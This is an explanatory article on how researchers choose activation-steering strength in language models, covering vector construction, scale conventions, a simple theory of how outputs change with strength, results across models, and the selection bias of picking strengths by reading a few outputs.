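# Choosing How Strongly to Steer a Language Model: Reading Outputs, Selection Bias and Held-Out Tests

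## What is steering strength, and why does someone have to choose it?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with some concept or behaviour, such as politeness or the refusal of requests, and adds a vector pointing that way as the model produces text. The steering strength, written α, is the number that multiplies this vector. (Papers also call it the coefficient, factor or multiplier.) When α is zero, the model writes as usual. An α that is too small has no visible effect, while one that is too large makes the text break down into repetition or nonsense. Any useful settings lie in between, but the technique has no rule for finding them, so someone has to choose. Often they generate a handful of texts, read them and keep the strength that looks best.

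### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers (3,072 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta) and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each layer computes something from the activations it receives and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that it forms a direct path from the model's input to its output. A vector that someone adds at a middle layer therefore stays in the total through the last layer. The model then turns the final activations into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats the process.

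Steering by adding a vector relies on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond, at least approximately, to directions in the space of activations, so that moving along a direction strengthens the concept. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey the evidence and find much stronger support for the claim that this is true of some concepts than that it is true of all. If a concept doesn't correspond to a direction, there may be no good strength at which to steer it.

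### From two piles of text to one vector

A common recipe for the vector is the difference of means. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, give an unusually concrete case: an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm. An artist rated all 529 paragraphs of the book on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for hurricane. The team ran the model over the 74 passages rated 2 or below and the 117 rated 10 or above, recorded the activations at the last token of each passage, averaged each group and subtracted:

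v = (average over calm passages) − (average over storm passages)

Subtracting the averages mostly cancels what the two groups share, such as English grammar, ships and Conrad's manner. It leaves the difference between calm and storm, along with anything else that differs between the groups. Those other differences can make steering much less effective. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A vector made by subtracting averages then lost 46% of its steering score because it carried the topic along with the concept.

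To steer, one takes the activation vector h of a token at some chosen layer and replaces it:

h ← h + αv

In the installation, a positive α pushes the prose towards calm and a negative α towards storm. The program repeats the addition for every new token. The model's weights never change, so switching off the addition restores the original model.

### Why training does not supply α

A model's weights get their values from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them again and again to reduce prediction errors. α had no part in that. The model trained with nothing added to its stream, which amounts to α = 0 throughout. The vector is no help either, since it comes out of a subtraction and not out of a search for whatever produces the best text. (Some methods do train the vector, among them one that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, include in their comparison, and then its length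 comes out of the training too.)

Subtracting the two averages gives α a natural unit, since α = 1 moves an activation by exactly the distance between them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 1 as its default. But that distance measures how far apart two sets of example texts lie, and there is no obvious reason why a new prompt should need a push of the same size. Many researchers also rescale v to length 1 before using it, which removes this unit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), which analyses the problem theoretically, describes the choice in practice as "largely heuristic".

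Someone would have to choose a steering strength even if they knew exactly how the model responds to each one, because the user wants both the intended behaviour and text that is coherent and on topic. Stronger steering tends to produce more of the behaviour, but it also moves the activations further from the values that the later layers received in training. The installation shows the resulting loss of coherence, although steering doesn't account for all of it. An automated judge marked 65% of passages as degenerate under the plain version of steering, but it also marked 50% as degenerate without steering, since a model's text degenerates anyway when it continues from its own output for hundreds of steps.

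How much damage is acceptable depends on what the text is for. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes the setting that shows the most of the wanted trait among those with an average coherence score of at least 75. Changing such a threshold can greatly change which strength is chosen. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four open models towards and away from seven behaviours, and set a limit on a cautious estimate of the accuracy lost on three standard tests. Raj then looked for the strength with the largest effect within that limit. With the same models and vectors, the best permitted strength was zero, meaning no steering, in 32 of 56 cases when the limit was 1 percentage point, and in none when it was 5 points.

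### One number, several scales

Papers report steering strength inconsistently. The size of the intervention depends on α, the norm of the steering vector (its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the norm of the activations it is added to, so reporting α alone is not enough.

A steering vector of norm 8, applied at strength α = 1.5, adds a vector of norm 1.5 × 8 = 12 to the activation. At a layer where activations typically have norm 100, this is a change of 12% relative to the activation's norm. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the activation's length increases only from 100 to about 100.7, and the addition mainly turns it, by about 7 degrees. At a layer where activations have norm 400, the same vector and the same α produce a change of only 3%.

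The raw multiplier, 1.5, hides all of this. Raj therefore reports a relative strength beside it:

η = |α| × (norm of the steering vector) / (average norm of unsteered activations at that layer)

Xenos and colleagues define α as a fraction of the norm of each token's activation, so α = 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as that activation, in any layer of any model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide another scale for steering strength. These networks learn to split activations into many rarely active features. Each feature has a direction, which can serve as a steering vector, and an activation value, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) stated strength as a multiple of the highest value a feature had reached on the SAE's training data. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times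 its maximum, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They usually used values between −10 and 10, and found that values around ±100 typically led to nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They clamped the feature, fixing it at the chosen value instead of adding to it, so the size of the change depended on how active the feature already was. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamp features, but state the value in absolute units, from 100 to 575.

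*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses steering vectors of norm 1, so "strength 5" means adding a vector of norm 5. The paper also measures the average activation norm at the steered layer in three open models. The shares in the table are the strength divided by that average.

| Model | Average activation norm | Strengths swept | Largest strength as share of norm | Strength 5 as share of norm |
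|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | −400 to 400 | 52% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | −10 to 10 | 29% | 14% |

A strength of 5 is a very small push in the Qwen model but a considerable one in the Llama model. On Templeton and colleagues' scale, it means five times a feature's maximum, which was enough to make Claude mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. On Xenos and colleagues' scale, it would mean adding a vector five times as long as the activation itself, far above their highest tested strength of 1.

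Knowing the model family is not enough to make steering strengths comparable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, because the Qwen model's activations were smaller, the reverse of the order in the table. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed strengths of 8 to 14 on Llama and 200 to 1,200 on Gemma, and attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the two SAEs' feature directions. That explanation seems wrong, because the paper's steering formula divides each direction by its length, which should remove that difference. Activation norms look like a better explanation, since Gemma's are about 22 times Llama's in the table.

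Shares of the norm are the best of these scales for comparing the size of a push across models, but they have limits. The percentage depends on which tokens are averaged. Qwen's norm is 1,577 on the tokens of the prompt but nearer 840 on the tokens the model generates, so a strength of 1,000 is either 63% or 119%. Pushes of equal relative size can also have different effects. Raj held relative strength at 0.20 and measured how far steering one behaviour shifted the others. The average shift was about 0.036 (on a probability scale from 0 to 1) at a point 42% of the way up the model's layers, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths tested. Random vectors with the same norm as the steering vectors barely moved the target behaviour. *ScopeSAE* (2026) accordingly treats the usable range as a property of each pairing of method and model. In its tests, doubling the strength from 10 to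 20 made outputs frequently incoherent.

### What else comes with the choice

The right strength depends on the set-up, including the layer, the token positions and the vector. Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 16 in three models with 32 layers, and layers 17 to 19 in a Qwen model with 28. Wei and colleagues add the vector only at the last position, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every position of the prompt, which gives the same α a larger effect. The vector depends on the two sets of texts used to build it, and changing those texts can alter its length as well as its direction.

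The sampling settings, which govern how the model picks each token from its probabilities, are easier to overlook. Wei and colleagues generated 150 tokens at a time with a repetition penalty and a temperature of 0.8 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked). *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) used temperature 0.7 and at most 128 tokens in one of its experiments, while Raj always took the most probable token and let answers run past 2,000 tokens. These settings can make a strength look better than it is, because a repetition penalty suppresses the looping that would otherwise reveal an excessive α, and a short limit may cut the text off before it deteriorates.

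To find a strength within a given set-up, researchers usually run a strength sweep, in which they apply the same intervention at a series of strengths and record what happens at each. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, producing 400 texts for a single feature, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes such searches as exhaustive and expensive. Few people want to read that many texts, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate outputs in place of a human reader. The judge that Xenos and colleagues used on one benchmark makes three separate calls to score each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

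The selection set is the group of prompts used to compare strengths, and the held-out set is a separate group used only to measure the result once the strength is fixed. For example, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* chooses the strength for each concept on five instructions and evaluates it on the rest. Choosing a strength on the test data would inflate the results, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* notes. Practice varies even within one study. On their personality and emotion benchmarks, Xenos and colleagues cross-validated the other settings of their method, checking each choice on prompts that had not produced it, but simply took the strength with the highest score.

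## What happens to the output as strength rises?

Many steering vectors have a usable range of strengths, where the effect is large enough for the purpose and the text is still good enough. Its width depends on how the effect and the damage to the text change as the strength α increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explained the shapes of these two curves using a model far simpler than a real one. Several groups have since measured the curves in real models.

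### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, concepts are sets of tokens that are equal in size and don't overlap. The paper's example splits a vocabulary of nine letters into lower-case, upper-case and Greek. Each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, and every token is more likely after a prompt of its own concept than after a prompt of any other concept. The model stores one vector h for each prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. It has no attention and no stack of layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so these probabilities match the training data exactly.

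Real prompts mix concepts, and an abstract concept such as honesty doesn't reduce to a list of words. The paper concedes both points. In return for these simplifications it gets an exact answer. Adding αv to h changes the probability of a token z to

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and M(z) is the push that the steering vector gives it. M(z) equals the average log-probability of z over the prompts that show the concept, minus the average over the prompts that don't. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

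### Words peak while the concept keeps rising

An invented four-word vocabulary illustrates the formula. The prompt is "The evening was", and the vector pushes towards joy, with M = 4 for "ecstatic", 2 for "happy", 0 for "quiet" and −1 for "grim".

| α | quiet | happy | ecstatic | grim | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 58% | 38% | 3.5% | 0.45% | 42% |
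| 2 | 11% | 53% | 36% | under 0.1% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 16% | 83% | under 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 2.6% | 97% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

"Happy" climbs to 57% at about α = 1.7 and then loses ground to "ecstatic". The rate at which a token's probability changes explains why:

change in p_α(z) per unit of α = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

The average M is taken over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and it increases with α. A token's probability rises while its own M is above the average and falls once the average exceeds it. Only the token with the highest M keeps rising indefinitely, and only the one with the lowest M falls throughout. Off-target tokens have lower values of M than target tokens, so they always peak at a lower α. "Quiet", for example, peaks at a slightly negative α, before any steering towards joy begins. Over some range of α, unrelated words therefore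 become less likely while several words of the target concept remain likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this range a "sweet spot". Past it, one word has nearly all the probability.

The last column of the table follows an S-shaped curve. If P is the total probability of the target concept's tokens, then

P(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + ν(α))))

where r is the log-odds of the concept without steering, and ν(α) adds up, from 0 to α, the gap between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it. (The paper writes the curve with the function tanh, which is the same shape rescaled.) The curve is flat while the concept is rare, steep in the middle and flat again at the top.

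On the lower flat part of the curve, the concept's probability can grow several-fold and still be too small for its words to appear in the handful of samples someone reads to judge strength. A modest further increase in α then seems to switch the concept on. At α = 4, the concept has almost all the probability and the text would repeat "ecstatic" again and again, but the upper end of the curve doesn't show this problem.

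### What steering costs

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. For small strengths the theory gives

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over prompts. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach and a push in either direction makes it worse. The first small steps are therefore cheap. In the four-word example, α = 0.1 adds 0.0018 and α = 0.2 adds 0.0075, about four times as much. The rule holds only near zero, though. At α = 1 it gives 0.167, while the true increase is 0.295.

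Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. They measure performance by how well the model predicts ordinary text, and a model steered towards joy should predict it less well. The drop therefore doesn't show that the steered text reads badly.

For very large strengths, they leave the toy model and prove a result about real transformers, which include a step called normalisation. It rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes its token scores:

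scores = normalise(h + αv + R(α)) · W

W is the matrix that turns activations into scores, and R(α) is everything the later layers do differently because of the steering. Those layers normalise their inputs too, so R(α) stays bounded while αv grows without limit. As α grows, the rescaled activation therefore approaches the direction of v. If the original activation has norm 100 and the added vector has norm 10,000, the activation contributes about 1% as much as the vector. The model then gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the user asked, and cross-entropy levels off because the output can't become any less related to the prompt.

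### The predictions in eleven real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion, and on twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying and mathematics. They built most vectors from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that didn't, though ten of each produced curves of the same shape. They plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most rose and then fell as strength increased, and a few kept rising. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. They found the predicted U-shape around zero in every model and a plateau at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as they steered harder towards evil.

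The S-curve prediction was less reliable, and the paper describes it as "more often true than false". To estimate the curve, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 texts per strength, and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, mark whether each text contained the concept. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 behaved less regularly than the other models, and the concept of lying gave messier results than joy. In some settings, a hyphen or a full stop became the most probable token over part of the range of strengths, and the concept disappeared from the text.

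One deviation came from the measurement. As the smallest Gemma model was steered more strongly towards evil, its evil score rose, dipped and rose again. The outputs behind the first rise contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had marked as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge, with examples of what should not count, removed most of that rise. Someone choosing a strength from the original scores might have picked one that made the model gloomy rather than evil.

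From the theory, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step way to select α:

1. Find α*, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Signs of this are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly changes with the prompt.
2. Between 0 and α*, take the strength that gives the most of the concept while some measure of damage, such as the rise in cross-entropy, stays within a budget.

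According to the paper, this shortens the search but doesn't replace it. Someone still has to set the budget and decide what counts as clear degeneration. The paper reports no trial of the procedure, so we don't know how well it selects a strength.

### When the judge asks for more than a word

The judge in those tests was deliberately lenient and accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. With a stricter measure, the curve rises and then falls. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, forms of misconduct such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, using a separate rubric for each one,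 and also scored its coherence and relevance to the question.

Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the top of the range. The decline in trait scores fits the theory better than it seems to, because the probability of pirate words may well keep rising while the scores fall. A string of pirate words does not imitate a pirate well, so a judge with a rubric will probably mark it down.

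Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling a model in the prompt how to behave. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. The two prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1, averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance, and about 88 for coherence. These figures don't show how much quality is lost with well-calibrated steering, because they are averages over all trials and the paper doesn't state which strengths were included. If the trials at 15 or 20 were included, much of the gap is due to oversteering, meaning strengths so high that the text becomes repetitive, unnatural or unrelated to the prompt.

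The results by type of behaviour are harder to use, because the sweep and the comparison with prompting rank the types differently and the paper doesn't explain why. In the sweep, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. In the comparison, personality traits scored 90.8 under steering and stock characters only 67.1. Public figures did badly in both. They scored 51.4 under steering in the comparison, against 89.1 for the prompted Llama, and there may be no usable range of strengths for them.

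Across the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the trait score (r = −0.045), so it did not predict how well a vector would work. In the case they show for the amount of data, a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples did best at low strengths, while vectors made from more examples kept improving at higher ones. A strength chosen for one version of a vector may therefore be wrong for the next, even when the behaviour and the model stay the same.

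### The range moves with the model

Some models tolerate a wide range of steering strengths. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested six strengths from 0 to 0.5 on Llama-3.2-1B and found that accuracy on two reasoning tests changed smoothly. Accuracy was higher than without steering across most of the range and began to fall only at 0.5. A rough choice from the middle of the range would have worked well.

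In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one method to steer two models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and only one model tolerated high strengths. A Llama 3 model improved steadily as the strength rose from 1.5 to 4.0. Qwen2.5-7B was fairly stable between 2.0 and 3.0, got sharply worse above 3.0 and scored near zero at 1.5. The score at 1.5 is odd because the same Qwen model answered 48% of the questions truthfully with no steering. Either weak steering did great harm or the score is a gain over the unsteered model. Weng and colleagues chose from strengths of 1.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5, so the lowest and highest options were both bad choices for Qwen. Llama was still improving beyond the highest option, so the sweep doesn't show where its usable range ends.

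*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) takes its candidate strengths from earlier work: 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. Differences in activation norms may explain part of this spread. The paper also found that the best strength depends on the method and the test, which those differences can't explain. Some methods gave more truthful answers at moderate strengths. On Mistral and Llama, answers from one of these methods won comparisons on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, far less often at higher strengths. Plain difference-of-means steering often did better on the same comparisons as its strength rose.

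### The range moves with the direction

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered models between two pairs of opposing values: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. They computed one vector for each pair, which they added to steer towards one value and subtracted to steer towards the other. A second model played a user over ten turns of conversation, and an LLM judge scored the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. The table gives the average coherence scores when the simulated user pushed towards the same value as the steering. Without steering, the Qwen model scored about 84 and the Llama models about 93.

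| Model and strength | Self-direction | Security | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, α = 3 | 87.7 | 25.0 | 86.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, α = 4 | 91.0 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, α = 4 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 91.7 |

At the same strength, the smaller Llama model wrote fluently when steered towards self-direction but fell into repetitive loops when steered towards security. The theory's rule for small strengths can't produce this asymmetry because it depends on α², which is the same for α and −α. The asymmetry appears at larger strengths, where the rule no longer applies. Universalism was the safe direction for Qwen and the harmful one for both Llama models, so the asymmetry isn't a property of the values themselves.

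The breakdown can also be abrupt. When the smaller Llama was steered towards security, its coherence was 90.3 at α = 3, 28.5 at α = 4 and 11.6 at α = 5. The sweep tested only three strengths, so the breakdown could start anywhere between α = 3 and α = 4. From α = 4 to α = 5, the measured shift in values barely changed, from −0.33 to −0.35, while coherence fell further. Steering Qwen towards power had a smaller effect at α = 5 than at α = 3.

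Liscio and colleagues reported their main results at the smallest strength that made a clear difference beyond the user's own influence, which was 3 for Qwen and 4 for the Llamas. They call this choice "a convention, not an optimum" because both the effect and the loss of coherence depend on the direction. The reason is sound, but it also means that a table at one strength compares directions at different points on their curves, some before coherence breaks down and some after.

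*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) found a similar mismatch between two moods. The study steered simulated survey respondents towards gratitude or a sense of lacking control, and compared the effect with that of a written text meant to induce the same state. For gratitude, steering had a weaker effect than the text at the lowest strength and a stronger one at the highest. For lack of control, steering already had a stronger effect than the text at the lowest strength. In both cases the effect kept growing with strength, but at the highest setting the scoring program could read only 72% of the gratitude outputs and 77% of the lack-of-control outputs, so the effects measured there exclude the rest.

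### The range moves with the prompt

The α at which each word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, because the formula for token probabilities contains p(z), which does. Suppose that in the four-word example, with the same model and vector, another prompt raises the starting probability of "ecstatic" from 0.1% to 1% and lowers that of "quiet" by the same amount. "Happy" then peaks at about α = 1.1 instead of 1.7, with a probability of 30% instead of 57%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt α to each prompt.

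A similar effect appears in Liscio and colleagues' conversations with a real model. Steering the smaller Llama towards self-direction at α = 5 gave a coherence of 69.4 when the simulated user also favoured self-direction and 56.6 when the user favoured security.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) keeps the direction fixed, varies the context and measures how far the whole curve of effect against strength shifts sideways. The idea comes from pharmacology, where a drug can need a higher dose in one patient than in another (a difference in potency) or have a lower maximum effect (a difference in efficacy). If a new context only shifts the curve, a higher α restores the effect, provided the text doesn't degrade, but if the context lowers the maximum effect, no α will restore it. These cases can't be distinguished by a single test at the old strength, because both look like a weaker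 effect. The paper's fits also rule out an effect that is simply proportional to strength, so one can't correct for a new context by multiplying α by the ratio of the two effects.

A strength can therefore work well on the prompts someone tried and badly on others. Averages make this harder to see. If coherence drops sharply on each prompt but at a different strength, the average over prompts falls gradually, and a middling score may come from a mixture of fluent and ruined texts. A small sample may also miss the ruined texts. If a strength breaks the text on one prompt in ten, five prompts drawn at random will all look fine 59% of the time, and twenty will 12% of the time.

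## How do researchers choose a strength by reading outputs?

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, chose their steering settings by reading outputs, and they cite three earlier teams that also searched by hand. The practice is evidently familiar, although three citations don't show how common it is. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), one of the three teams, are unusually frank in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* about how they searched, what they left out and how they picked the examples they printed.

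### A few minutes per vector

Turner and colleagues demonstrated their method on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They built each vector from two short prompts instead of two collections of text. To make the love vector, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" just before layer 6. They then added the vector at a strength of 5 to the first few tokens of a new prompt, "I hate you because". The steered model continued the prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

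Computing such a vector takes only two short runs of the model, so a researcher can try one, read the output and try another almost at once. Most of the vectors the team showed took only minutes to find. They adjusted the layer, the strength and the wording of the prompt pair, and ended up with quite different strengths.

| What the vector pushes towards | Added before layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
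| Love, away from hate | 6 | 5 |
| Praise, away from hurting | 6 | 15 |
| Wanting to die | 10 | 3 |
| Weddings | 20 | 4 |
| Anger, away from calm | 20 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues nonetheless write that the settings are stable in practice and that users needn't repeat the search for each use. That may be true for one vector across similar prompts, but different vectors can need different strengths. The love and praise vectors needed strengths of 5 and 15 at the same layer.

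The search sometimes failed. After about an hour, the team had not found a vector that made the model write in French. Subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle" produced English text in which "appelle" was the name of an animal. The team acknowledged that they might have missed something simple. A search by hand can't rule that out, because it ends when the searcher gives up.

The anger vector still gave readable text at a strength of 2,000, although the team's published sample isn't noticeably angry. A wedding vector at the same layer worked at a strength of 4 but ruined the text at 100. Normalisation partly explains this, because it makes the effect of added strength level off, and at a strength of 10 the anger vector was already nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to.

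The team said they didn't know why the wedding vector failed, and normalisation doesn't explain it. The number of tokens altered may matter. The anger vector altered two tokens near the start of a long prompt, while the wedding vector altered at least six of the eight tokens in a short one.

### How the team chose what to show

Someone who reads outputs to choose a strength usually also picks which outputs to publish. For each demonstration, Turner and colleagues generated three completions with steering and three without, and printed the pair they found most compelling. They picked the love example from a larger pool of 30 because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity. Of twelve vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, they dropped one because its first three completions were unusually unimpressive. A public notebook shows all three completions for each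 of the others.

The team also published failures. Besides the French vector, these included a love vector that had little effect unless they subtracted "Hate", and an attempt to make the model shout a set phrase whenever it wrote "goose".

The researchers also checked whether the demonstrations depended on luck in sampling. They had fixed the sampling settings before the experiments began and used a single random seed, so they repeated the demonstrations with two more seeds. They later came to think their sampling settings were odd, so they asked an outside researcher to find good settings for the unsteered model, without revealing their own. All the demonstrations worked again with the new settings, and the team thought they looked more impressive.

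The team reran the same prompts with the same vectors and strengths, so none of this tests the search that produced the vectors. That search usually covered strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. Whole numbers in those ranges give 342 combinations, and the team also tried various prompt pairs. They acknowledge that their statistics on this part are incomplete, so a reader can't tell how many attempts it took to get the twelve successes.

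The team warned that such demonstrations can mislead because of small samples and availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They therefore also measured how well the steered model predicted ordinary sentences. With a wedding vector at layer 16, its predictions on other subjects began to worsen at strengths above 3. Several of the printed demonstrations used larger strengths, and the team concluded that some of these had probably damaged the model, even though the text had looked good enough to print.

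### The weakest push that works

Yang and Jia used inspection more narrowly, in a study of why models so rarely retract a wrong answer they have just given. When a user asks for a politician born in New York City, a model may answer "Hillary Clinton" and stop, even if it can say where she was born when asked. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when questioned separately, and let the model continue from each one. Without steering, the models retracted from 11% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 26% (Llama3.1-8B) of their wrong answers to birthplace questions.

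Their steering vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated quiz questions. They interpret it as the model's belief that its answer is right. They subtract it in several layers at the last token of the answer and do not steer later tokens. If they are right, the model should take the answer back.

The researchers chose the layers and the strength by trying various settings with 10 extra wrong answers and reading the results. They looked for the fewest layers and the smallest effective strength that kept the text natural.

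| Model | Layers steered | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 6 to 14 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 to 18 | 2.5 |
| Olmo2-7B | 8 to 30 | 1.5 |

Certain words were signs of oversteering. When they steered Llama at layers 0 to 30, it consistently wrote "nor" straight after the answer, as in "Giannina Braschi nor Omar Cabezas are not the answer I am looking for." When they doubled Olmo2's strength to 3.0, it often wrote "Nope" or "notwithstanding" in the same place, with no punctuation before it. These outputs do retract the answer, so the retraction rate alone would have given no reason to prefer the lower settings. The Llama case also shows that the number of steered layers is a second way to control strength, because each added layer pushes the model further.

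Yang and Jia then measured the effect on answers they had not used to choose the strength. On 1,202 answers to birthplace questions, about half of them wrong, steered Llama retracted 93% of the wrong ones. On 826 answers to questions asking for a child of a named parent, steering raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted from 15% to 77%. With steering, the other two models retracted between 70% and 84% of wrong answers across the two sets. The effect on Llama also held under three changes to the prompt, with retraction rates of 83% to 89%. It held as well when the model sampled tokens randomly instead of always taking the most probable one.

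The ten examples were all wrong answers, so they couldn't show what steering does to right ones. Judging from the published figures, steered Llama also retracted about 87% of its correct answers to birthplace questions. This doesn't matter in an experiment on whether belief drives retraction, but it would make a chatbot useless. For practical use, Yang and Jia propose steering towards retraction only when a separate classifier marks the answer as wrong. In their test of this method, Llama retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were in fact wrong.

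The chosen strength didn't always suit a new format either. In one experiment, Yang and Jia added "is" after the answer so that the model couldn't end its sentence there. Llama's settings still worked, but Olmo2 needed a strength of 5.0 for steering to have an effect, although 3.0 had been too strong in the original format. Even at 5.0, it retracted only 14% of wrong answers to the questions about parents. For mathematics problems, they changed the set-up again, steering Llama at layers 0 to 18 and at ten tokens instead of one.

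### A house that came from the random seed

Researchers who steer image models can also choose a strength by looking at the pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They wanted pictures that show what each feature inside the model responds to. Their method needs a starting image that already hints at the feature, which they get by steering. Like Templeton and colleagues, they state the strength in multiples of the feature's maximum.

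The researchers generated images at strengths of 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 1,000, laid them out in a grid and picked the best by eye. They did this for raw channels, which are single numbers in the activations, and for SAE features, where they also tried 500. For the raw channels, strengths below 50 gave almost nothing of interest, though channel 5 at strength 10 showed a shape like a house.

The house came from the starting noise. The same shape appeared on unrelated channels when the researchers used the same random seed, which fixes that noise, and the push was presumably too weak to change the shape. Without that comparison, a viewer could easily have concluded that the channel represents buildings and that 10 is a good strength for it.

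The mistake was revealed by keeping the seed, swapping in an unrelated vector and checking whether the effect remained. Looking at that one picture could not have revealed it. The same comparison works just as well for text. Turner and colleagues ran a similar control on GPT-2-XL, adding random vectors of the same length as their anger vector. At a strength of 1, they saw no change in the kind of text the model wrote. At 10, the text did shift, but it stayed about as coherent as before.

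Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose strengths of 50 for raw channels and 500 for SAE features as compromises. They preferred middle values because these produced a recognisable object without determining what the final picture would show. Of the twelve raw channels they display, 50 looked best on six, 100 looked best on five, and 10 and 50 tied on channel 5. Agreement was weaker for the SAE features, where 500 alone looked best on three of the eight displayed.

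They also tuned the rest of the method by eye, using the six channels and six SAE features with the most promising starting images. Adding noise during the optimisation helped some features and harmed others, so they ran the method with and without it and reported the better picture for each feature. They judged the final results by eye too because, as they point out, there is no accepted measure of how interpretable such a picture is.

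### What a reader notices

Choosing a strength by reading outputs takes little work. Yang and Jia needed ten examples to find a workable strength, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 384 texts at every strength to plot a curve. Researchers who plan a full sweep still have to choose its range, and a few minutes of reading is usually enough for that.

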